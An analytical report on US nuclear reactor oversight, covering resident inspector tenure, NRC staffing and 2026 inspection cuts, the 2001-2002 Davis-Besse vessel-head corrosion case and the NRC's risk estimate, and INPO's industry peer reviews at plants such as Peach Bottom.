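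A longer stay gives residents more time to learn a complicated plant and spares their families a move. Hanson (2025) supported the change in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, arguing that compulsory moves made the posts harder to fill. The NRC's comparison with other agencies found that none of them worried about objectivity. Most of the Energy Department's site representatives stay at one facility for their whole careers, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the department's nuclear weapons sites, dropped its limit in 2022. This is weak evidence that long stays are harmless, because the comparison reported the agencies' opinions and did not test whether their inspectors had become more lenient. Several agencies were also short of staff, which gave them a reason to avoid limits.

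Supervisors and visiting inspectors from the regional office provide another check, since they can notice what a resident has stopped questioning. The NRC also tracks whether residents get experience beyond their own plants. That measure was rated red for 2025, according to the NRC's *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (2026). The NRC blamed the government shutdown late that year and expected the measure to recover in 2026.

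### Vacancies and lost experience

The same assessment found that seven resident offices were less than 90% staffed in 2025, an improvement on earlier years. If staffing is averaged over the year, a two-person office would fall below 90% when one post was vacant for about ten weeks. The NRC sends temporary inspectors to cover such gaps, but they do not know the plant as well.

The wider agency has been losing people faster. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, found a net loss of about 500 staff, or about a sixth of an agency of roughly 3,000, between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. In 2024, Congress gave the NRC new powers to hire directly, pay more flexibly and award bonuses. By July 2026 the agency had given performance bonuses to 18 people and had not used the other two powers. It told GAO that it first needed to finish a reorganisation and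 a workforce study.

Some of the shortage was deliberate. At a June 2025 briefing, NRC officials described a hiring freeze with limited exceptions and expected about 10.8% of staff to leave that fiscal year. The agency had hired 105 people since the fiscal year began, about 172 fewer than in 2024.

New recruits also need time to qualify. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Qualification Programs* (2025) found that the agency had no adequate system for tracking staff qualifications, and that many employees relied on personal reminders to complete refresher training. Earlier investigations had found unqualified staff doing work that required specific qualifications. The audit covered the whole agency, so it does not show that unqualified people were serving as residents. The Commission now also accepts applicants with physical science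 backgrounds or equivalent experience, but has kept the existing training.

### Operators pay, but do not choose

Federal law requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget, excluding certain activities, from the companies it regulates. The latest fee schedule took effect on 17 August 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Streamlining Select Rules of Practice and Procedure*, a digest of government notices. Operators pay an annual fee for each reactor and separate fees for services such as inspections and licence reviews. They cannot choose their inspectors, negotiate the fees or withhold payment because they dislike a finding.

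Fee funding could still influence the NRC. Between 2000 and early 2026, 13 American reactors closed and four started or restarted. Each closure leaves fewer operators to share the agency's costs, and a 2019 law caps the annual fee per reactor, so the NRC can raise the remaining operators' fees only up to that limit. This gives the NRC a financial interest in keeping reactors open. Companies that pay for inspections also have a reason to lobby for fewer of them.

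Operators pay most of the NRC's costs, but Congress decides how much the agency may spend. During the 2025 shutdown, the NRC fell behind on its baseline inspections because Congress had not passed a budget. A resident inspector's salary also does not depend on whether the plant's owner is satisfied. This addresses the concern that one operator could buy a lenient inspector. It does less to address the influence of the industry as a whole, which can lobby Congress and the NRC however the agency is funded.

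### Fewer inspection hours

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to make its oversight more efficient. Executive Order 14300, which narrowed the ACRS's work, also directed the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens on operators. In July 2025 the agency told inspectors to complete the minimum number of samples in each inspection procedure. They had previously aimed for a number between the minimum and maximum.

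NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, a staff paper from February 2026, proposed larger cuts. Combined with the 2025 changes and a separate plan for security, they would reduce routine inspection by 38%. The annual total would fall from 2,018 hours to 1,245, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*. These totals count direct inspection by residents and visiting specialists. The two residents will still be at the plant full time.

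The Commission approved the plan on 25 March 2026. It ended five of the residents' separate procedures, on floods, heat exchangers, maintenance, plant modifications and performance data, and moved their most important parts into other procedures. Inspectors will spend less time on boric acid corrosion, signs of which residents had seen at Davis-Besse. In NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the Commission also changed a 175-hour engineering team inspection from every year to every three years. It asked that regional inspectors learn licensing work as the agency shifts resources toward it, and that residents train for some of the specialists' inspections.

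The staff's case rests on the industry's record since 2000. Events that could have led towards core damage fell by about 60%. Emergency reactor shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the programme's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. From 2015, the average number of findings worse than green each year was about 70% lower than before, although changes to the security thresholds explain part of that drop. Required inspection hours fell by only 7% over the same 25 years.

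The first two figures are good evidence that plants have improved, because neither depends much on how hard inspectors look. They do not show how much inspection is enough, because plants achieved this record with about 2,000 hours of inspection a year, which may have contributed to it. The staff acknowledged that they could not derive the right number of hours from the trends.

The NRC also changed the test for whether a failure is more than minor, so it will document fewer green findings. Its staff had good reason to want a clearer test, because inspectors in different regions had applied the old one differently. The gap between regions was widest in 2013. Operators must still correct every violation, but outsiders will see fewer of the small failures that might reveal a pattern. At least one staff member formally objected to the change, and the NRC has not published the objection.

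Security inspection is changing more sharply. In April 2026 the NRC approved a programme that uses about half the resources of the previous one. Since 1991 the agency has run mock attacks to test plants' guards. After 2028 the operator will conduct one exercise and produce the evidence itself while NRC staff observe, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

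*NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change*, a statement by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, stresses that more than 1,200 inspection hours will remain and that plants that perform poorly will get more. The Commission has also kept the option of restoring inspections if safety declines significantly, but this protection depends on noticing the decline in time. The combination of changes is also a concern. When the Commission extended residents' stays, its staff advised that other safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity. Six months later, the Commission reduced visits by regional inspectors, who are one of those safeguards.

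Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, two senior Democrats on the congressional appropriations committees, wrote to the NRC on 18 September 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They supported efficient regulation but doubted that the agency had adequately assessed the combined effects of 27 rulemakings and the changes to inspection and security. They asked it to provide, within 15 days, staff dissents, a list of inspections it had deferred or narrowed to make room for the work, and the conditions under which it would restore a requirement. The Commission had already ordered a review of cumulative effects, but set the deadline at two years after the main new rules become final.

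### Independence from the White House

An executive order in February 2025 required independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit regulatory decisions to the White House before finalizing them. In June the White House dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democratic appointee whose term ran to 2029. The Atomic Energy Act lets a president remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Hanson said he was dismissed without cause. Former commissioners and members of Congress also objected to a remark attributed to an official of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting group, who reportedly expected the NRC to "rubberstamp" reactor designs that the Energy Department had already approved.

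Stein argues in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that critics overstate how independent the agency used to be. Presidents have always chosen commissioners, with the Senate's consent, and the White House reviews the NRC's budget. Congress has also overturned NRC policies. For Stein, the essential protections are independence from industry and the freedom of NRC staff and the ACRS to give their own technical advice.

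Stein is right about the history, but choosing a commissioner gives a president less control than the power to dismiss one at any time. A commissioner with a secure term can vote for an expensive shutdown and keep the job. Hanson's dismissal may make commissioners more cautious about acting on a serious finding when the president doesn't want them to, though it did not change what resident inspectors may see or write.

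## Davis-Besse and the shutdown order that was not issued

In November 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse, a reactor on the Ohio shore of Lake Erie, by the end of the year. They suspected cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. The operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to keep the reactor running until the end of March, and the two sides agreed on a shutdown date of 16 February 2002. Three weeks after the shutdown, workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid. The NRC had full legal power to stop the plant, and its resident inspectors had worked there for years.

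### How boric acid gets through steel

Davis-Besse is a pressurised water reactor, in which water under high pressure carries heat away from the fuel. The water contains boric acid because boron absorbs neutrons, which helps control the chain reaction. The acid can corrode the carbon steel that makes up most of the reactor vessel, so the vessel has a thin stainless steel lining.

The vessel's lid, or head, was a carbon steel cap 6 inches thick and 18 feet across. Sixty-nine tubes called nozzles passed through it, most of them for the control rods that slow or stop the reaction. The nozzles were made of alloy 600, a nickel alloy that can crack under stress in hot water. If a crack goes through a nozzle's wall, coolant can escape past the lining and reach the carbon steel.

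This usually does little harm, because the escaping water flashes into steam and leaves dry crystals of boric acid, which do not corrode steel. But if some of the water stays liquid, evaporation concentrates the acid, and moist acid can sit against the metal under a dry crust. In tests that the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse reported in 1987, boric acid solutions corroded carbon steel at about 0.4 inches a month, fast enough to get through 6 inches in 15 months.

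Even a tiny leak can supply enough acid. GAO, which investigated the NRC's part in the case, cites FirstEnergy's later estimate that the nozzle beside the hole had leaked 0.025 gallons a minute. The NRC allowed up to 1 gallon a minute of leakage from unidentified sources, forty times as much. It allowed no leakage through the vessel or its nozzles, but that rule helped only if someone knew where the water was coming from.

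### What the inspectors saw

Unidentified leakage at Davis-Besse was about 0.06 gallons a minute or less until mid-1998, then rose to as much as 0.8. FirstEnergy repaired a faulty valve in 1999, and the NRC judged that the repair had worked. But leakage afterwards was between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons a minute, at least two and a half times the old level.

Boric acid was also spreading through the containment building. Between late 1998 and May 2001, FirstEnergy cleaned it off the air coolers, which had seldom needed cleaning before, 28 times. The acid clogged the radiation monitors' filters hundreds of times, and the filters also collected rust. NRC inspection reports in 1999 described these problems as a "distraction to plant personnel".

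The clearest warning came during the refuelling outage of 2000. A FirstEnergy official later recalled showing one of the two resident inspectors a report with photographs of rust-coloured boric acid on the vessel head. The inspector did not remember them but had no reason to doubt the official, and told GAO that they would not have seemed significant at the time. The other inspector had quite possibly read the report, by their own account, and would have expected FirstEnergy to clean the head before restarting. The company's work orders and later reports indicated that it had cleaned the head, but much of the acid remained.

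The resident inspectors had good access to the plant, but they did not know what rust and boric acid on a vessel head could indicate. Others at the NRC had known since at least 1979 that the acid could corrode reactor parts, and the agency wrote to operators about it in 1988. The regional inspector who oversaw the head inspection in 2000 did not know about the NRC's letters and bulletins on the subject. Inspectors told GAO that they had little time to read the agency's long technical reports on emerging problems.

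Information also failed to travel up from the plant. Resident inspectors, regional staff and headquarters spoke every day, but they routinely passed on only what they already considered important. The regional branch chief responsible for the inspectors reported never being told about the acid in the coolers and filters, and said the news might have prompted a closer look. The regional office was busy with plants in worse trouble. Its post of senior project engineer for Davis-Besse was vacant for most of the year to June 1998 and again from September 1999 to May 2000, a period that included the 2000 outage.

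The NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it gave the plant less attention. The oversight process that began in 2000 also kept minor issues out of inspection reports, so the reports stopped mentioning the leakage, which was below the limit. In 1999 the NRC had closed an office of about 33 people who looked for patterns across plants. That office might not have helped, since it had not identified boric acid corrosion as a priority either.

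### The bulletin and the draft order

In early 2001 the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around some of its nozzles. The NRC had worried less about cracks that run along a nozzle, because they usually leak long before the nozzle breaks. A crack that runs all the way around can sever the nozzle. The reactor's pressure would then shoot it out of the head and leave a hole through which coolant would escape.

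That August the NRC sent a bulletin to the operators of all 69 American pressurised water reactors. It recommended inspections by 31 December for the twelve reactors that already had cracks or were highly likely to develop them. An operator that wanted to wait had to explain why its reactor would still meet the rules. Staff chose the December date, which had no technical basis, because five months seemed long enough for operators to arrange a shutdown and book scarce inspection equipment.

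Operators of ten of the twelve reactors met the date. The NRC gave one reactor at D.C. Cook in Michigan until 19 January, because that reactor had already been shut down for about a month that autumn. FirstEnergy proposed to inspect Davis-Besse at its next refuelling, due to start at the end of March 2002. The company based its case for waiting largely on its inspections of the head in 1996, 1998 and 2000, and sent photographs. NRC staff considered the photographs too poor to justify a delay, and counted only the 1996 inspection.

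FirstEnergy's workers had a limited view of the head, which they inspected through 18 openings, each 5 by 7 inches, in the structure above it. For more than a decade, the company had put off a modification to improve access, mainly because of the cost. In its talks with the NRC, it also raised the expense of an extra shutdown, the region's winter electricity supply, the shortage of inspection equipment and the additional radiation dose to workers.

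The staff were not persuaded. All six other reactors by the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles. On 16 November the director of the NRC's reactor regulation office sent a draft shutdown order to the agency's top manager. Without the inspections, the director wrote, "adequate protection of the public health and safety cannot be assured". The NRC's lawyers had no legal objection. The commissioners received the draft on 21 November and were told that the staff intended to issue it after at least five working days. These details come from a December 2002 report by the NRC's Inspector General.

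### The agreement to run until February

On 27 November an NRC manager called FirstEnergy's president and asked whether the company could do anything to make the order unnecessary. FirstEnergy sent a list of offers that afternoon. It would shut down by 16 February, which it said was the earliest it could get new fuel. It would also lower the coolant temperature from 605°F to 598°F to slow any cracking, do less maintenance on backup systems while the reactor was running, and dedicate an operator to starting emergency cooling after an accident.

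One NRC official told GAO that the measures were "window dressing", since seven weeks at a slightly lower temperature would hardly affect a crack. Staff thought the dedicated operator would reduce the risk more, but after accepting the offer they learned that FirstEnergy had meant someone with other duties as well.

Between 12 and 16 staff members met on 28 November. When the manager in charge asked whether to accept the offer, three people preferred to issue the order. The manager then asked, more narrowly, whether anyone expected a nozzle to be ejected or another serious event to occur before 16 February, and nobody did. The next day the three told the office's director that they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal dissent, and the director accepted the offer. The Inspector General found no minutes of the meeting and no list of those present. The NRC sent FirstEnergy its written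 reasons for the decision a year later.

FirstEnergy shut the reactor down on 16 February as agreed. According to the Inspector General, the company found 24 cracks in five nozzles. Only one ran around a nozzle, and it did not go all the way through the wall. The cracking was no worse than the staff had predicted.

In early March, during repairs, workers found the cavity beside one of the nozzles. It was about 5 inches long and up to 5 inches wide, and it went through the full 6 inches of carbon steel. Only the stainless steel lining, about a third of an inch thick, held back the coolant. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. According to Nuclear Engineering International, an NRC inspection team concluded that signs of the corrosion dated from 1998 or earlier and that the company had missed several chances to notice them.

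In May 2004 the NRC released a preliminary estimate that the head would have held for 2 to 13 months after the shutdown date. The lower end of that range falls in mid-April 2002, about two weeks after FirstEnergy had first wanted to stop. The estimate is very uncertain, but it suggests that the staff's insistence on an earlier date may have mattered. An order in December would have revealed the cavity about seven weeks sooner still, and better inspections could have revealed it years sooner.

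### The risk estimate

The NRC had no specific guidance on when to shut down a plant that might be unsafe, so its staff borrowed five safety principles from guidance on licence changes. In September 2001 they concluded that Davis-Besse failed four of the five, including the requirement that any increase in the risk of core damage be small. By 30 November, the risk requirement was the only one they expected the plant to meet clearly. They now had their own estimate of the risk, which seems to have been a major part of their argument. Some officials told GAO they had relied on it, although at least one had ignored it.

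The estimate multiplied two numbers. The staff put the frequency with which a cracked nozzle would cause a loss of coolant at 0.02 a year, or once in 50 years. FirstEnergy supplied the other number, a probability of 0.0027, or about 1 in 370, that such a loss would go on to damage the core. Then:

increase in core damage frequency = 0.02 per year × 0.0027 = 0.000054 per year

The suspected cracks added 54 in a million a year to the plant's core damage frequency. The frequency from all other causes was between 40 and 66 in a million a year, so the suspected cracks had roughly doubled the total.

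The delay from 31 December to 16 February was 47 days, or 0.129 of a year. The added probability of core damage during the delay was therefore:

0.000054 per year × 0.129 years = 0.000007

This is 7 in a million, or about 1 in 140,000. The NRC rounded the delay to a tenth of a year, which gave 5.4 in a million, and then reduced that to 5 in a million. It told GAO that the reduction accounted for uncertainties, which is odd because uncertainty is normally a reason to give a range.

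Even these figures exceeded the NRC's guidelines. The agency would normally refuse a licence change that raised the core damage frequency by more than 10 in a million a year, and the estimate for Davis-Besse was more than five times that. An official also cited guidance on temporarily relaxing a plant's operating rules, under which an added probability above 0.5 in a million is unacceptable. The staff's estimate was 5 in a million, ten times that limit.

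In 2004 the NRC defended the decision by averaging the extra risk over a full year and assuming it was zero after the shutdown. The average was about 5 in a million a year, within the guideline for licence changes. GAO's consultants, three professors of nuclear engineering, compared this averaging to excusing a driver who goes 100 miles an hour a tenth of the time because the car is in a garage the rest of the time. GAO found no evidence that anyone had done this calculation before February 2004.

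The NRC does similar averaging when it assigns a colour to an inspection finding, as with the broken pump in the previous section, but there it is grading a fault that has already ended. When a regulator uses the same method to decide whether a hazard may continue, almost any hazard will pass if the period is short enough. The NRC's better argument was that it had sometimes allowed much higher risks at other plants for short periods, although it had not recorded that reasoning at the time.

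The consultants had more serious objections to what went into the estimate. The staff had considered only cracks that might sever a nozzle. They left out corrosion of the head, as well as lengthwise cracks, which rarely break a nozzle but let acid reach the steel. The consultants thought the NRC should have anticipated corrosion, given the industry's tests and the experience of French plants. An internal NRC memo had recognised the possibility in 1994 but concluded that corrosion would take at least six to nine years to threaten the head.

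The staff also did no uncertainty analysis, which would have shown how much the estimate could change if the inputs were wrong. The consultants believed the range would have been so wide that the estimate would be of questionable value. One NRC official who knew some of the cracking data had favoured the shutdown order because the data were too limited to show that a nozzle ejection was unlikely enough.

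Multiplying by 0.129 makes any annual figure about eight times smaller, but it does not correct an error in that figure. Suppose the staff had known about the cavity in December and had put the chance that the lining would burst within 47 days at 1 in 10. That number is invented, but with FirstEnergy's 0.0027 it gives:

0.1 × 0.0027 = 0.00027

This is about 1 in 3,700, nearly forty times the risk in the original sum. FirstEnergy's 0.0027 was doubtful too, because it assumed that emergency cooling would work about as well as expected. After a loss of coolant, pumps eventually have to reuse water from the bottom of the containment building, drawn through screens that keep out debris. NIRS, an anti-nuclear advocacy group, pointed out in 2003 that these screens had turned out to be grossly undersized. When the NRC later analysed the plant's combined faults, it put the chance of core damage in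 the year before the shutdown at about 6 in 1,000, more than a hundred times the annual figure its staff had used.

### Whether the operator's finances decided it

The Inspector General concluded that the decision was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. The company's president had told the director of the reactor office that an early shutdown would be costly. Staff acknowledged they had considered the cost, and the director said this was appropriate as long as safety was maintained. One of the NRC's goals at the time was to reduce unnecessary burdens on operators.

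The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, replied nine days later on behalf of all the commissioners. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Meserve (2003) called most of the findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He wrote that staff had agreed to the delay only after deciding unanimously that it raised no significant safety concern, and that the bulletin had always allowed an operator to justify a later date. He described the draft order as a precaution in case FirstEnergy failed to justify one. He also argued that the inspection had confirmed the staff's predictions about cracks, and that it was unfair to judge the staff by corrosion they had not known about. Meserve accepted that the staff should have documented the decision sooner and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's offers.

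The Inspector General was plainly right in one sense, since FirstEnergy wanted the delay largely to save money and there would otherwise have been much less to negotiate about. It is harder to establish whether the NRC staff accepted a greater risk to help the company. GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute that charge, but this only partly defends the NRC, because its own guidance required it to keep records that would have helped settle the question.

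Meserve was right about the bulletin and the cracks. The unanimous vote is weaker evidence, because it showed that nobody expected an accident within seven weeks, while the NRC's legal test was whether it had reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. Three people at the same meeting had also wanted to issue the order. The complaint about hindsight is a fair defence of the individuals who attended, but a less convincing one of the agency, which had known about boric acid corrosion for two decades and had inspectors at a plant with large amounts of boric acid and rust.

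The draft order was about cracks that might eject a nozzle, and those cracks were fairly mild. Nobody had proposed shutting Davis-Besse down because of corrosion. Some critics therefore went further than the evidence allows, including NIRS, which argued that the inspection had vindicated the staff and managers who first wanted the order.

GAO concluded that the process behind the NRC's decision lacked credibility, but it did not necessarily question the decision itself, given what the NRC knew and the absence of an accident. GAO's judgement is easier to support than either the Inspector General's account of the motive or the Commission's near-complete defence.

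### Legal power and the operator's information

The NRC could have stopped the plant without a court battle. FirstEnergy's president told the Inspector General that the company would have shut down voluntarily before 31 December if the NRC's technical staff had remained unconvinced, and that a telephone call would have been enough. The director of the reactor office confirmed that FirstEnergy had said so.

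Yet many staff members told the Inspector General that they were unwilling to act against an operator without absolute proof of a violation. A leaking nozzle would have been a violation requiring a prompt shutdown, but only an inspection could prove a leak, and an inspection required a shutdown. GAO called this a Catch-22. Meserve denied that the NRC had ever demanded absolute proof, and said that the draft order rested on the broader test of reasonable assurance. He described the draft accurately, but that does not explain why so many staff members described a stricter standard.

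The bulletin had asked operators to justify any delay. By late November, the commissioners' assistants were asking the staff to explain why Davis-Besse would be safe on 31 December and unsafe a few days later. The staff had no good answer, because they had chosen the date for convenience. The burden of proof had shifted from FirstEnergy to the NRC, although FirstEnergy still held most of the evidence about the vessel head. In 1956 the reactor safeguards committee had objected to missing evidence at Fermi 1 but had no power to act. The NRC had that power in 2001, but still found it hard to use when evidence was missing.

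Some of this dependence was avoidable. GAO pointed out that various NRC officials already knew part of what FirstEnergy had left out, and that the agency could have asked for the rest. The staff had not independently reviewed the results of the earlier head inspections or how much acid they found.

FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC staff. In January 2006 it accepted that federal prosecutors could prove that its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC while arguing for the delay. Juries later convicted two former employees. If FirstEnergy had described the 2000 inspection honestly, the NRC would have known that the company restarted the reactor with acid still on the head. But the staff already distrusted the photographs from that inspection enough to give the inspection no credit in their risk estimate. They could have insisted on better evidence before agreeing to any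 delay.

### The shutdown, the fines and the reforms

On 13 March 2002 the NRC told FirstEnergy that the company would need the agency's approval to restart Davis-Besse, according to a letter in NRC (2002). The plant stayed shut for two years. FirstEnergy replaced the vessel head and the plant's management, and a special NRC panel oversaw the work. One of the last obstacles was safety culture, meaning whether people at the plant put safety ahead of production. In a company survey in November 2003, about 17% of workers still believed that management cared more about cost and schedule. The NRC approved the restart in March 2004 on condition that FirstEnergy commission annual independent assessments of its safety culture for five years.

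The shutdown cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, more than half of it for replacement electricity, compared with about $60 million for an ordinary refuelling outage. In 2005 the NRC fined the company $5.45 million, the largest penalty it had ever proposed, and the 2006 agreement with prosecutors cost another $28 million. The fine and the agreement together cost about a twentieth as much as the shutdown. The prospect of a long closure was a much stronger financial reason to look after the vessel head than any fine, but this incentive works only if managers believe that something may be wrong.

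The NRC's lessons-learned task force made 51 recommendations in September 2002. It wanted inspectors to learn about boric acid corrosion and nozzle cracking, keep questioning what operators told them, and follow up recurring problems. It called for closer examination of vessel heads, regular checks on operators' corrosion programmes, and tighter requirements for detecting small leaks. It also wanted the NRC to study experience at other plants, including foreign ones, verify that operators acted on its bulletins, and set minimum staffing levels for resident inspectors.

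By March 2004 the NRC had carried out 21 of the recommendations. It rejected two, including one to examine how operators weigh costs when they plan inspections and repairs. GAO estimated that the new duties would add at least 200 inspection hours per reactor each year, and warned that the agency would need more inspectors or would have to neglect other work. The 2026 cuts instead reduce inspections, including those for boric acid corrosion.

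The task force did not examine the decision to drop the shutdown order, partly because the Inspector General was already doing so. GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, including how to judge the quality of the evidence, and develop a way to assess safety culture. The ACRS had also asked for work on safety culture. The NRC rejected both GAO recommendations. It argued that its existing guidance covered the vast majority of cases, that its most senior managers could decide the rest, and that judging an operator's culture was subjective and came too close to managing the plant. It later moved partway towards both by adding safety culture to its oversight process in 2006 and writing a procedure for urgent decisions that rest partly on risk estimates.

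## Peer review by the nuclear industry's own institutes

While the NRC was inspecting Davis-Besse, reviewers from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) also visited the plant every couple of years. American reactor operators founded, fund and govern INPO. It has no legal power to fine an operator or stop a reactor. It relies on the other operators to put pressure on one that ignores its advice.

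### Why operators police one another

On 17 August 1979, less than five months after the accident at Three Mile Island, NRC staff met people from two operators and the industry's research institute to discuss setting up INPO, according to an NRC attendance list. That October the Kemeny commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". INPO began work in December.

Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains that companies agreed to let their peers inspect them because each company's standing depended on the worst-run plant in the country. After an accident, the public and the government do not distinguish carefully between good and bad operators, and Three Mile Island had damaged the standing of the whole industry. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for offshore drilling,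 quotes Rees's description of the danger as "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities".

Rees's theory explains why the industry would want to repair a bad plant. It also suggests that companies share an interest in keeping the public from hearing about that plant, because they suffer from one another's bad publicity.

The Chernobyl accident of 1986 showed that damage from a nuclear accident could cross borders, and in 1989 operators from around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). INPO runs WANO's regional centre in Atlanta, one of several, which covers plants in the United States, Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, and some in China. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, said in an interview that INPO helps WANO in large part to reduce the risk that a badly run plant abroad will affect the plants INPO is responsible for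 (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*).

INPO's budget is about $110 million a year, mostly from members' dues, which depend on how many sites and reactors each member has. Its board is made up of senior executives from the operators, mostly chief executives. The operators together can therefore choose the reviewers and cut their pay, but no single operator can. INPO matches industry salaries, which helps it hire people who know as much as the staff they review. The Union of Concerned Scientists has asked whether the industry's money compromises INPO's impartiality.

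### How a review runs

American plants have a full WANO peer review about every four years, with a smaller INPO visit halfway between reviews. INPO describes both in its chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. A full review has usually involved 18 to 25 people. In 2011 about a third of a typical INPO team were permanent inspectors, a third were industry staff on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were peers who joined for a single review.

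The oil spill inquiry reported that peers on INPO's review teams could not come from the company under review. But INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) lists evaluators from the host company among those who supplement a team. Including them could help the plant accept the findings, though it makes the team slightly less independent.

The process takes five to six weeks, according to the 2011 account. The team spends two weeks preparing and studying data from the plant, then two weeks on site. The team then takes another week to discuss its findings and write the report, and perhaps one more to go over the results with INPO's president.

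On site, reviewers observe control room crews handling simulated emergencies and, where the timing allows, refuelling, start-ups and fire drills. They also examine maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, training and how managers lead. They compare all this with INPO and WANO's shared written standards, which are deliberately more demanding than the law.

Evaluators' notes from a December 1985 visit to Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, now in the NRC's files, provide an example of a finding. The standard was that managers and supervisors should monitor and improve work at the plant. The evaluators cited their 1984 finding that managers and supervisors were not sufficiently involved in watching and coaching staff, and their recommendation that managers observe work more often. A resident inspector might have noticed the same problem but would have had trouble naming a regulation it violated.

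INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of nuclear safety). The ratings grew out of indicators that INPO prepared for a 1983 meeting of chief executives. They are based on the evaluation and the judgement of team leaders and senior managers, rather than on a calculation like the one for core damage frequency. The company's chief executive hears the result at an exit meeting, often along with impressions that the team could not fully document. The plant later responds to the written report with a list of corrective actions, which the next team checks.

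Since 2014 INPO has also monitored plants between visits, using monthly data from operators. In 2021 it began scaling its mid-cycle visits to each plant's performance, and the basic team is now four people. Place told Gallier that just under 70% of stations were in the category that gets the least attention, and that INPO wants 90% there by 2030. This saves effort at good plants, but it depends on INPO knowing which plants are good, and the NRC wrongly thought Davis-Besse was one.

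### Pressure in place of legal power

INPO's best-known method is to embarrass executives whose plants have poor grades in front of their peers. It holds a conference for chief executives each year, usually in November. In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill described how INPO's president gathered the heads of the 26 companies that ran American reactors in a private room and told them every site's grade. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and the others could offer to lend staff to a struggling plant. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, the best grade. About 40% of sites had a 1, 40% to 50% had a 2, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4.

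Insurance adds financial pressure. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer owned jointly by the operators, covers damage at the plants and the cost of replacement electricity. It charges less for sites with top INPO ratings. It also requires operators to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight. When the inquiry reported, no operator had tried the second option, and NEIL could look at the ratings in INPO's office but not take copies. Under the arrangements INPO described in 2026, NEIL can have copies of the evaluation reports.

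If an operator still does not respond, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board of directors. The last step is to suspend the company's membership, which would make insurance hard to get. In 2007 INPO wrote that it had never needed to suspend a member. The untested threat may be very effective, or members may doubt that INPO would carry it out.

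When INPO finds something that the law requires an operator to report, it first tells the operator. If the operator does not report a failure to comply with federal rules, INPO must make sure the NRC knows about it. This duty may not apply to many of INPO's most serious criticisms, which concern poor management that may not violate any rule.

INPO relies on persuasion except in training. NRC rules require operators to train their staff properly, and the agency accepts INPO accreditation as a way to meet that requirement. INPO evaluates the training programmes, but a separate board decides whether to accredit them and can put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. At least three of the five members who sit on each case come from outside the nuclear utilities, and the NRC nominates some of the people eligible to serve. INPO has no board with similar independence from the industry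 to decide its plant ratings.

### Peach Bottom

Admirers of INPO often cite the Peach Bottom plant. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant down in March 1987, which taught the industry that INPO had real influence. But INPO's president, Zack Pate, gave a different account of the shutdown in a letter to the head of a committee of the operator's board, dated 11 January 1988, and the NRC has a copy.

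In December 1984 INPO evaluators found clear signs of decline at the plant, which Philadelphia Electric operated, and told the company's two top executives. The evaluators said managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront or correct poor work, partly because they expected headquarters to overrule them. INPO returned early, in December 1985, and rated the plant 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". Management was so defensive at the next meeting that Pate sent a special letter about it. In April 1986 INPO made a follow-up visit, and Pate met the executives privately about a control rod error.

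The NRC had similar worries. In its own assessment in June 1986, the agency criticised managers for poor oversight and a defensive attitude. INPO evaluated the plant again in October and found enough improvement to raise the rating to 4. In November, the NRC's chairman met privately with the company's chief executive.

Late in 1986 Philadelphia Electric hired six General Electric engineers to work alongside the control room crews and make them more professional. The crews resented them. The engineers complained to the company's management without success, then reported the crews' behaviour to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because staff had been sleeping on duty.

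The NRC therefore acted on a tip from people inside the plant, and Pate's letter does not credit INPO with the shutdown order. INPO had been warning the company for 27 months. The plant had run for about 15 months after first receiving the lowest rating, which is hard to reconcile with the inquiry's statement that a 5 triggers a shutdown. INPO had correctly identified weak supervision, but its letter indicates that it learned how bad the crews' conduct was only after the shutdown. Its teams announced their two-week visits in advance, so they were unlikely to find anyone asleep.

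INPO had more effect afterwards. The company's first recovery plan mostly blamed the control room crews. In August 1987 Pate told the board committee that the plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that its improvements would probably not last because headquarters had not changed. At a public meeting in September, the NRC also rejected the company's explanation. INPO again rated the plant 5 that month.

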